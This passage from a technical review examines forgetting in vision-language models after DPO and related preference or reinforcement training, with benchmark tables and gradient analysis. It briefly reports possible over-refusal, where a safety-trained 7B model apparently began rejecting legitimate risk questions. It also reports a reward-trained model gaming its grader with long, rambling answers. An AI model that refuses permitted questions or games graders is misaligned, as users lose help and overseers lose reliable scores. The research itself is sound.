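The studies so far used a handful of benchmarks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, trained three models on their 120,000 comparison pairs and tested them on 27 benchmarks. They used a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose responses get clearly different scores from a reward model. They added an SFT loss where it helped and kept the image encoder frozen. The paper does not state whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning for the rest of the model.

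The table shows some of the scores before and after training, including the main falls.

| Test | InternVL2 1B | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 75.2 → 77.1 | 57.7 → 60.2 | 62.3 → 69.3 |
| Mathematics in images (MathVerse) | 12.3 → 12.8 | 17.5 → 17.6 | 16.4 → 18.5 |
| General knowledge (MMStar) | 45.8 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 39.6 | 61.8 → 62.6 |
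| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 72.4 → 72.8 | 56.9 → 56.9 | 81.4 → 81.2 |
| High-resolution scenes, English (MME-RealWorld) | 33.6 → 36.6 | 34.6 → 34.4 | 48.4 → 47.0 |
| High-resolution scenes, Chinese (MME-RealWorld) | 44.1 → 43.1 | 32.1 → 31.1 | 54.0 → 53.4 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 51.5 → 54.9 | 55.4 → 55.2 | 66.4 → 65.8 |
| Identifying risks | 49.6 → 58.6 | 65.8 → 67.4 | 82.0 → 76.0 |
| Unsafe behavior (lower is better) | 46.6 → 38.9 | 65.4 → 47.1 | 40.2 → 13.9 |

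Here, LLaVA-OneVision 7B became much safer and better at conversation, and most of its other scores rose. The same model lost 27 points on average when Zhu and colleagues fully trained it on one narrow task after another. Broader data is a likely reason for the difference, although the training method and settings also differed.

The breadth of the preference data also makes forgetting harder to detect. The data include charts, mathematics and text in images, so higher scores on those subjects show that the model learned what it was taught. Abilities outside the data are a better test of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues note that their data have few images of very high resolution, and the losses cluster there. Seven of the nine results on high-resolution and everyday scenes fell, though by 1.4 points at most. The data also have no dedicated questions about several images at once, but all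 three models improved slightly on those.

The 7B model's score fell most, by six points, on identifying dangerous objects and assessing risks. The two smaller models improved on the same test. The 7B model may have started refusing legitimate questions about danger, since it also rejected 95.8% of the harmful instructions that testers had hidden in images, up from 79.5%. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

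Narrower preference data can cause more forgetting. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5 7B on 750,000 pairs, nearly all of them short image captions. They ranked the pairs with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. After training, LLaVA's score for naming the main object in a photograph rose from 40.0% to 47.4% over nine datasets. Its scores fell on questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another (62.0% to 59.3%) and about text in images (58.2% to 56.4%). Its average over six general benchmarks fell by 0.9 points.

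A smaller model, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, dropped from 52.1% to 47.8% on the questions about text. Ouali and colleagues had cut the share of text images when they built their dataset, which may partly explain the drop. It can't fully explain it, because the 3B and 7B versions of MobileVLM-v2 lost almost nothing on the same questions. Ouali and colleagues do not state whether these runs used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

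Ouali and colleagues also tested HA-DPO, an earlier method that uses GPT-4 to build preference pairs that discourage invented objects. LLaVA's average on the six benchmarks barely changed, going from 68.8 to 69.0, but its image descriptions became much less complete. The original LLaVA mentioned 51.0% of the objects it should have, and the HA-DPO version mentioned only 33.6%. With CLIP-DPO the figure was 47.8%, and the share of descriptions containing something invented still fell by more than half. The HA-DPO model had probably not forgotten what the missing objects look like, but it was less useful for anyone who wants a full description, and a benchmark of short questions doesn't measure that loss.

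### Nine kinds of DPO on medical models

If a model forgets after preference training, the cause may be the preferences or simply more training on the same material. Separating these causes requires a matched SFT run. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) included one in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They applied nine variants of DPO to two medical models with 7-billion-parameter backbones, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each model, they drew 10,000 examples from its own instruction-tuning data and used them both for SFT and as the basis for the preference pairs. They tuned the SFT and DPO settings separately. The paper does not state whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

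The variants differ in whether the model learns to reject a wrong answer, a damaged image, or both. The table gives results for six of the nine. "Questions" is accuracy on questions about scans and pathology slides. "Reports" is roughly the percentage of a radiologist's findings on a chest X-ray that the model's report covers.

| Training | LLaVA-Med: questions | LLaVA-Med: reports | HuatuoGPT-Vision: questions | HuatuoGPT-Vision: reports |
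|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 21.9 |
| DPO against answers with errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 22.3 |
| DPO against the model's answers to a noisy image | 39.0 | 17.7 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| DPO on the model's own best and worst answers | 39.0 | 18.3 | 52.7 | 22.1 |
| DPO against a noisy image | 40.0 | 12.2 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| DPO against a cropped image and the answer to it (mDPO) | 41.9 | 12.8 | 50.9 | 21.5 |
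| DPO against GPT-4o's errors and a partly noisy image (MMedPO) | 40.1 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 22.1 |

All nine variants of preference training made both models better at answering questions. Seven of the nine made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete, in the worst case by 5.0 points, or about a third of the original score. SFT on the same examples lowered completeness by 4.9 points, so most of the damage probably came from the extra training on those examples and not from the preferences.

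HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports hardly changed under any method. The two models differ in backbone and earlier training, and Kim and colleagues did not investigate which difference made one more fragile.

Two reviewers, a physician and a medical student, looked at 40 X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. Severe misreadings of the image appeared in 82.5% of the untrained model's reports. The trained models made fewer of these errors, and DPO against GPT-4o's errors lowered the share to 57.5%. But the number of reports that were too vague about location (for instance, "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe") rose from 9 to 22 with DPO and to 24 with SFT. This may explain some of the lost completeness.

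The length of training also made a large difference. Kim and colleagues' main results come from three passes through the data, after which every DPO version of LLaVA-Med answered questions at least as well as the original model. After a fourth pass, all nine had accuracies between 32% and 38%, below the original model's 39%, while the SFT model stayed at 41%. Several of the DPO models recovered a little on the fifth pass, but only one got back to 39%. HuatuoGPT-Vision was again more stable, and none of its nine versions fell below the starting accuracy in five passes. Testing a model at only one stopping point can therefore miss a loss that appears after one more pass.

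Kim and colleagues then built better-targeted pairs, in which the rejected answer gets a single detail wrong, such as left for right. DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions from 38.7% to 45.5%, well above any of the nine earlier variants. They tested this version only on questions, so we don't know whether its reports got worse as well.

### Preference stages in recent open models

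Several developers of open models now routinely follow SFT with preference training. A popular method is mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines a preference loss like DPO's, a loss that scores each answer on its own, and a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer, as SFT does. The third loss is included because DPO's loss can fall even while preferred answers become less likely. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models for phones. The instruction-following versions are trained with SFT and then MPO, while the reasoning versions get reinforcement learning instead.

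*Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its MPO data in more detail. Of the 580,000 samples, 90,000 (about 16%) are text-only preference pairs, which is a sensible precaution. Li and colleagues' data had no text-only prompts, and theirs was the only study above to measure text-only ability. The others tested models only on images or video, and left out unified multimodal models such as Janus-Pro.

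To measure how much a model forgets during preference training, developers need scores from just before and just after that stage, including some on text-only tests. Counting the benchmarks on which a method comes first is not enough. In *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025), the full method had the best score on 7 of 10 benchmarks with Qwen2-VL 7B and on 6 of 10 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Those counts would be the same whether the model had lost a tenth of a point or ten points on the remaining benchmarks.

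In at least one recent study, performance fell after MPO with a LoRA adapter. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) examined clinical models whose predictions shift when the prompt merely mentions a brain scan. The MPO run took about 12 hours on one processor. The researchers could not choose between two explanations for the fall, because whether an answer in their preference pairs mentioned MRI was correlated with whether its prediction was correct, and the model could have learned from either difference. To test the explanations separately, they would need new pairs in which the two differences vary independently. The same problem can affect any preference dataset in which the better answers are also longer, vaguer or more cautious.

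## Why can preference training damage abilities its data do not cover?

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities that the model and its reference model give to the answers in the training pairs. It does not measure changes to the model's other answers or to its answers to other prompts. Training can damage these answers through the gradient of the loss, which determines how each step changes the weights. The amount of damage depends on the pairs, on how far training moves the model, and perhaps on whether the model generated the answers itself.

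### What a DPO step does to the weights

For one pair, write $z$ for $\beta\{h(y_w) - h(y_l)\}$, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities are constants and drop out when we differentiate $z$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-z)\;(g_w - g_l),$$

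where $g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$.

The vector $g_w$ is the direction in weight space that raises the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected answer. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales each pair's contribution to the step. It is 0.5 for every pair at the first step and shrinks toward zero as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. The constant $\beta$ multiplies the whole step and also appears in $z$, where it determines how quickly $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks as the gap widens.

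The reference model appears only inside $z$. It can therefore make a step smaller, but it has no influence on the step's direction.

### How a preferred answer can become less likely

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12, relative to the reference model. The gap is $-2 - (-12) = 10$, so $z = 1$, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$, but the preferred answer is now $e^{-2} = 0.135$ times as likely as under the reference model.

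These figures are log-probabilities of whole answers, so they make the change in each token look larger than it is. In an answer of 100 tokens, a fall of 2 means that each token is on average about 2% less likely, which is a small change but in the wrong direction.

The two gradients show when this happens. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by approximately

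$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

The preferred answer loses probability if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be longer than $g_w$. Two captions that differ in a single detail share most of their words, so their gradients can point in very similar directions. The rejected answer's gradient tends to be longer when that answer has more tokens or contains words to which the model assigns low probability.

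Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, saw preferred answers become less likely when they trained LLaVA-1.5 on preference data with LoRA. They added an "anchor", an extra loss that grows when a preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Without the anchor, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating itself in 6.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 0.6% with it. The 13-billion-parameter model did so in 4.6% of descriptions without the anchor and 0.8% with it.

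### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, some answers outside the pair must become more likely.

Language models compute probabilities in a way that favors answers that are already likely. At each position, the model gives every token a score, and the tokens' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of their scores. A training step that lowers one token's log-probability lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. For example, if a model naming a vehicle gives "bus" 60%, "truck" 39% and "tram" 1%, a step of size 1 on the scores that pushes "tram" down changes the probabilities to about 65%, 34% and 0.2%. "Bus" gains about five percentage points, mostly from "truck", because "tram" had only one to lose.

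Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, call this the "squeezing effect". They argue that the weight DPO gives each pair shrinks too slowly to prevent it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight only falls to 0.2 once the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 14. By then, the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one have dropped by a factor of about a million, but the weight is still two fifths of its initial value.

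One experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, on 10,000 simple captioning examples and compared its output before and after on another 1,000. With standard DPO, about 45% of the probability moved from some tokens to others, and the most likely token often ended up with over 80%. A variant that weakens the push against answers to which the model already assigns low probability moved about 15% of the probability and left the top token at 50–60%. Standard DPO also made the model overconfident. The model's calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with standard DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with the variant.

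Even so, standard DPO did not lower the model's scores on general benchmarks. MMBench stayed at 84.9%, and MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, rose from 70.2% to 71.1%. Squeezing mostly strengthens the answer that was already most likely, so a multiple-choice test may not detect it. It is more likely to show up as repetitive text or misplaced confidence. The study trained a vision-language model on preference data, and its method diagram includes LoRA, but it did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. It measured the shift in probability only on captions similar to the training data.

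### Nothing holds the model in place on other prompts

The same reasoning applies to prompts that have nothing to do with the training pairs. Take any other prompt and answer, and let $g_o$ be the gradient of that answer's log-probability. One DPO step changes the log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\;g_o \cdot (g_w - g_l).$$

The same reasoning applies here as for the linear unit in the first section, with gradients in place of inputs. Training on the pair leaves the other answer unaffected only if that answer's gradient is orthogonal to the difference between the pair's gradients. The gradients for an algebra problem and a photograph of a street may overlap only slightly, but both inputs pass through the language backbone, and thousands of small changes can add up.

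RLHF's penalty gives somewhat more protection than DPO because it applies to answers the model itself produces. If probability drifts toward a caption outside the preference pair, the model will eventually produce that caption during training. The reward model then scores it, and the penalty counts its log-ratio. DPO does not sample from the model during training, so such a caption can gain probability without affecting the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, but the two are equivalent only at the exact optimum and with enough comparisons to determine the rewards of all answers, which takes far more than a few thousand pairs.

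Neither method checks the model on prompts outside its dataset. If every prompt in the dataset is about a photograph, RLHF computes its penalty only on answers about photographs, so it too would miss a decline in the model's algebra.

In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence from the reference model. In DPO, it controls how far apart the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses can move before a pair stops contributing much to the model's updates. At a gap of 10, a pair's gradient weight is 0.48 with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.27 at 0.1 and less than 0.01 at 0.5. A low $\beta$ therefore lets pairs the model has already learned keep changing it for longer. A high $\beta$ limits movement on the training pairs, but protects other abilities only indirectly.

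### Which preference pairs do the most damage

Some pairs should cause more damage than others, since the gradient depends on the answers. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used the gradient to identify three features of a pair that they expected to affect how far the weights drift and how well the model learns:

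- The reference margin is the difference between the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one, under the reference model. If it is large and positive, the model already has the preference and learns little from more training. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing tendency.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the preferred answer minus the number in the rejected one. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so in a lopsided pair the loss can respond mainly to length.
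- Word overlap is how closely the vocabulary of the prompt and preferred answer matches that of general tests. It is measured with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. Kim, Lian and colleagues expected more overlap to mean more interference.

To test each feature, the researchers sorted a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness into fifths, from lowest to highest expected risk, and trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each fifth. Forgetting is the average drop in score, in percentage points, across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and following instructions. Preference gain is the increase in how often the model assigns a higher log-probability to the preferred answer in an unseen pair.

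| Feature | Forgetting, lowest-risk fifth | Forgetting, highest-risk fifth | Preference gain, lowest-risk fifth | Preference gain, highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Word overlap | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The first two features predicted forgetting, but word overlap did not. The gradient argument about interference therefore failed for forgetting, at least with a measure as crude as shared vocabulary, although the model did learn less from pairs with more overlap. Almost all of the reference margin's effect came from the riskiest fifth of pairs, and the second-riskiest fifth caused a loss of only 0.84 points.

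The selection method, BALIGN, rescales the three risk scores, adds them with an adjustable weight on word overlap, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The table compares training on these pairs with training on all pairs and on a random 5%. Each cell gives forgetting, then preference gain.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness |
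|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selected 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. The random 5% sample alone accounts for 58% to 97% of it. On harmlessness, the selected pairs reduced Llama's forgetting by only 0.15 points more than the random ones, a difference too small to mean much. With three passes and batches of 128 pairs, the full helpfulness set takes about 1,000 training steps, and a 5% sample takes about 50. The clearer benefit of careful selection is that the model learned the preferences at least as well as it did from the full dataset.

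Training on the full helpfulness dataset hurt Llama most at following precise instructions, where its score fell from 80.6% to 70.7%, and at grade-school mathematics, where it fell from 84.9% to 76.3%. A weakness of the preference measure, shown in the worked example, is that a model can rank the preferred answer higher while both answers become less likely.

Kim, Lian and colleagues fully fine-tuned text-only models with DPO and did not try adapters. Their results show that ordinary preference data can lower scores on unrelated abilities by several points. It is unknown whether preference pairs about images have the same effect, but anyone with such a dataset can compute the reference margin and the length difference before training.

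### Does on-policy training forget less?

RLHF trains a model on answers it has just written (on-policy data), while DPO usually uses pairs of answers chosen before training begins. Several recent studies have found that models forget less when trained on-policy, but most of these studies rewarded correct answers instead of using preference data. They usually used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

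Training on a model's own answers (on-policy data) would plausibly cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT uses samples from a target distribution, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model being trained. Someone else's answer may contain words that the model would almost never choose, and SFT trains the model to make them likely. On-policy training only changes how often the model gives answers that it already sometimes gives.

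*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on seven sets of image questions, one after another, without preference data. After SFT, accuracy on the seven tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level during training, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO. The table shows scores on general tests when the model was prompted to reason before answering. ReMax, another on-policy method, compares each sampled answer with the model's most likely one.

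| Test | Original model | SFT | GRPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-level image questions (MMMU) | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Text-only knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 35.4 |
| Presence of objects (POPE) | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

The difference between SFT and GRPO is large, and the comparison includes a text-only test, which most of the preference studies lacked. But ReMax lost 12.1 points on that test despite being on-policy. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the ReMax model scored 41.0, slightly above the original model's 40.0, so part of its loss probably comes from how it writes out its reasoning.

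#### Separating the learning rate from the source of the answers

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, and SFT's tenfold higher rate could account for some of its forgetting. GRPO also learned less on one task: it raised accuracy on questions about pathology images from 21.8% to 41.3%, while SFT raised it to 62.2%. GRPO finished ahead on several other tasks. The main results come from single training runs.

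The learning rate can affect how much vision-language models forget. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) compared SFT with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-VL to classify small photographs, varying the learning rate and the length of training. GRPO consistently caused little forgetting. Forgetting under SFT depended heavily on the settings, and high learning rates improved accuracy on the new task but caused catastrophic losses in other abilities. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-VL on spatial reasoning, then removed its image encoder and retrained the encoder. The encoder from the SFT model still did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO model did about as well. Neither experiment used preference data.

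Lowering the learning rate does not seem to be enough to make SFT match reinforcement learning at learning a new task while keeping old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot-control model that takes images as input. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept more of their old abilities than models trained with SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with five times as many passes through the data.

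In experiments on text-only models, Chen and colleagues also varied the source of the answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. Updating the answers as the model changes seems to matter. Li and colleagues' rejection sampling used answers from the starting model only. On LLaVA, it did better than standard SFT but still reduced performance on one text test.

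The explicit KL penalty explains less than one might expect. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one in their reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues found similar average accuracy on the seven tasks without it, but training became unstable and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. Without the penalty, their model's POPE score also fell to 74.2 when the model reasoned before answering, but the score rose when the model answered directly.

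#### Is it the data or the amount of change?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training forgets less because it changes the model's behavior less. They measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. In a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, it explained 71%.

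For the small network, they could also calculate which correct labels would require the least change in behavior, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. On this account, on-policy sampling is one way to find a nearby solution, and fixed data can work as well if it requires equally little change. Chen and colleagues dispute how general the rule is, because the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

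Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. If all of GRPO's sampled answers to a question get the same score, none beats the average and the question has no effect on the weights. SFT, however, trains the model toward the given answer even when that answer is far beyond its ability. Chen and colleagues object that REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, also forgot little. Their result counts against only part of the explanation, because REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one also makes no update when every answer is wrong.

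#### What this means for preference data

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the closest test of a preference loss, on a science task. They used SimPO, a loss on pairs of answers like DPO's but without a reference model. When they trained a model on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, it forgot about as much as with SFT. A form of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from sampling the model's own answers, not from training against incorrect ones. The pairs reflected correctness rather than human preferences, and the model handled only text.

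Yang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on preference data, and they call on-policy data the key to DPO. They use "on-policy" for answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, whoever wrote them. Their reasoning starts from the weight DPO gives each pair. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a correction written by GPT-4V from −200 to −150. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the gap is 50, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the weight has shrunk to 0.007. The pair now has almost no effect on training, although the model will still effectively never write the correction.

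OPA-DPO first uses SFT to make the corrected answers more likely, then runs DPO with the resulting model as the reference. With 4,800 examples, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's image descriptions that contained something invented from 34.7% to 11.6%. Without the SFT step, the share was 22.6%. OPA-DPO also moved the model much further from the original, with an average KL divergence per token of 0.371 on 200 heavily corrected answers, compared with 0.039 for DPO alone.

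OPA-DPO therefore makes DPO learn more, but it is not evidence that on-policy data prevents forgetting. Yang and colleagues checked general helpfulness mainly with LLaVA-Bench, where the 7B model's score went from 83.0 to 83.2. The model's descriptions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in each picture, and its accuracy on the hardest POPE questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often. They did not test text-only abilities, and all their runs used LoRA.

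The small divergence after plain DPO may help explain why vision-language models have usually forgotten so little in preference training. If so, a higher learning rate or more passes through the data could make them forget more. Consistent with this, every DPO version of the medical model LLaVA-Med fell below its starting accuracy on the fourth pass.

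## What part do conflicts between images and text play?

Researchers use the phrase "modality conflict" for three problems that can occur separately:

- Mismatched training data: the questions about images call for a narrower set of skills than the text from which the language backbone learned.
- Contradictory inputs: the image and the text in one prompt disagree, as when someone asks about the color of a ball and the photograph has no ball.
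- Competition for shared weights: training for one ability changes weights that another ability uses, as when one model both answers questions about images and generates images.

Any of these conflicts could lead to forgetting, but a contradictory prompt can also cause wrong answers even when a model has forgotten nothing. The main training experiments below all used LoRA and did not compare it with full fine-tuning, so they can help identify causes of forgetting but cannot establish whether adapters prevent it.

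### Image data with a narrow range of tasks

A language backbone learns from essays, computer code, translations and conversations. The answers to questions about images are usually just an object's name, a number or a short description. Training on these questions and answers provides no examples of many of the backbone's text skills, and LLaVA's scores on text-only questions fell after visual instruction tuning.

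Images may not be essential to this kind of forgetting. Zhu and colleagues' bird and counting tasks both used photographs, but only the counting task caused much forgetting. Kim, Lian and colleagues' preference pairs contained no images, yet training on them lowered scores on unrelated tests. A mismatch in the data doesn't always cause forgetting either, since LLaVA's text scores rose after Li and colleagues' preference training on questions about images.

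To isolate the effect of the images, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same preference pairs, one with the images and one with written descriptions in their place, and then compare their text skills. None of the studies covered so far did this.

### Training on questions that contradict the image

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 20,000 examples in which the question contradicts the photograph. If a photograph shows a dog surfing and the question asks what color the ball is, the model should reply that there is no ball. The photographs and original questions came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4o-mini replaced an object, attribute or relationship in each question with one that didn't fit the photograph. A language model also wrote a reference answer pointing out the mismatch, and human annotators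 checked the results.

They trained five open models on these examples with LoRA. SFT made one pass through 10,000 examples. Reinforcement learning used only 1,000, because longer training made models collapse. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of +1 if the two agreed and −1 if they didn't. This was not preference training in the strict sense, since it used no pairs of answers and no reward model fitted to people's choices.

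Llama 3.3 and a GPT-4o model both graded the final results. The table uses the GPT-4o grades because training had rewarded answers that Llama 3.3 approved. It shows the percentage of answers that accepted the false premise, across 2,000 unseen questions. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
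| InstructBLIP 7B | 70.6 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.6 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 67.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 40.6 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 48.0 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

Four of the models learned to notice false premises, and reinforcement learning worked better than SFT. InstructBLIP learned almost nothing from SFT, and its improvement after reinforcement learning is misleading. About 300 episodes into training, its answers jumped to the maximum length and became repetitive and full of irrelevant remarks. Rambling text contains fewer false claims about a ball, but the average grade for answer quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. Results also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

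Zhang and colleagues then measured the alignment tax on nine general image benchmarks. InstructBLIP lost half of its MMBench score after SFT, and three quarters of its AI2D and MM-Vet scores after reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL 7B barely changed on most of the tests. LLaVA-1.5 was the most stable of the five models, and LLaVA-NeXT improved on a benchmark of hallucinations and visual illusions.

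All five models trained on the same contradictory questions, so the contradictions alone can't explain why InstructBLIP did so badly. Its collapse into repetition is enough to explain the loss after reinforcement learning. The loss after SFT is harder to interpret. InstructBLIP normally gives very short answers, and training on full-sentence corrections may have disrupted the way it answers MMBench's multiple-choice questions. The study doesn't report a control run on the same photographs with ordinary questions, which would have shown whether the contradictions mattered.

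### Wrong answers without forgetting

Contradictory text can lower a model's accuracy without further training. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on questions about images. With the image alone, the models answered between 82.5% and 86.8% correctly. When the prompt also included text that contradicted the image, 30.1% to 47.3% of the answers matched the image. The weights were the same in both tests, so the models still had their visual ability despite the lower scores.

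Conflict tests can also exaggerate a small weakness in vision. The researchers blurred the images shown to Qwen3-VL in steps:

| Image | Correct with the image alone | Matching the image despite contradictory text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 47.3 |
| Slight blur | 84.1 | 40.0 |
| Moderate blur | 77.4 | 14.1 |
| Strong blur | 65.1 | 3.2 |

Moderate blur lowered the score by eight points with the image alone and by 33 points with the contradictory text. If preference training weakened a model's vision only this slightly, a benchmark of contradictory prompts could make the damage look catastrophic. Researchers who use such a benchmark before and after training should therefore also test the images without the text.

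The order of the inputs and the way images are processed can also affect which input a model follows. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models two false passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. On one of their two datasets, reversing the order of the passages changed which form eight of the models mostly followed. When the researchers prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, without changing any weights, the model went from slightly favoring pictures of text to clearly favoring ordinary text.

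They then tried to correct this instability by training Qwen2.5-VL 7B with DPO and LoRA on 1,834 preference pairs. Each prompt had a factual question and a picture of a passage containing a false answer, with the true answer preferred and the false one rejected. When the picture came first, the model followed the text about 5.4 times as often as the picture before training, and about 16 times as often after. When the text came first, the model favored the picture, and DPO only reduced the ratio from 5.3 to 4.8.

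The rejected answer in these pairs always came from a picture, so the model could have lowered its loss by learning to disregard all pictures of text, including accurate ones. SFT on a broader mixture of examples made the model less likely to follow misleading pictures and slightly more likely to follow reliable ones. But Lee and colleagues measured only which evidence the trained models' answers followed, so we can't tell whether either method caused forgetting.

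The clinical study *Prompts Without Evidence* gives another reason to interpret falling multimodal scores carefully. Qwen2.5-VL 3B had an F1 score of only 0.153 when identifying depression from written patient records. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) Adding material about brain scans raised the score by up to 0.58. Most of the gain appeared when the prompt mentioned a scan but included no image, and replacing the scan with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog, didn't consistently lower the scores. Preference training removed most of the advantage that came from the wording. The fall in multimodal performance after training may therefore reflect the loss of a misleading cue rather than a decline in the ability to read images.

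### How DPO can learn a preference without the image

DPO can also teach a model to rely on text when the prompt contains no contradiction. As a rough sketch, suppose that each log-ratio in its loss has a part $a$ that depends only on the question and answer, and a part $b$ that also depends on the image $m$:

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big] + \big[b(y_w, m) - b(y_l, m)\big].$$

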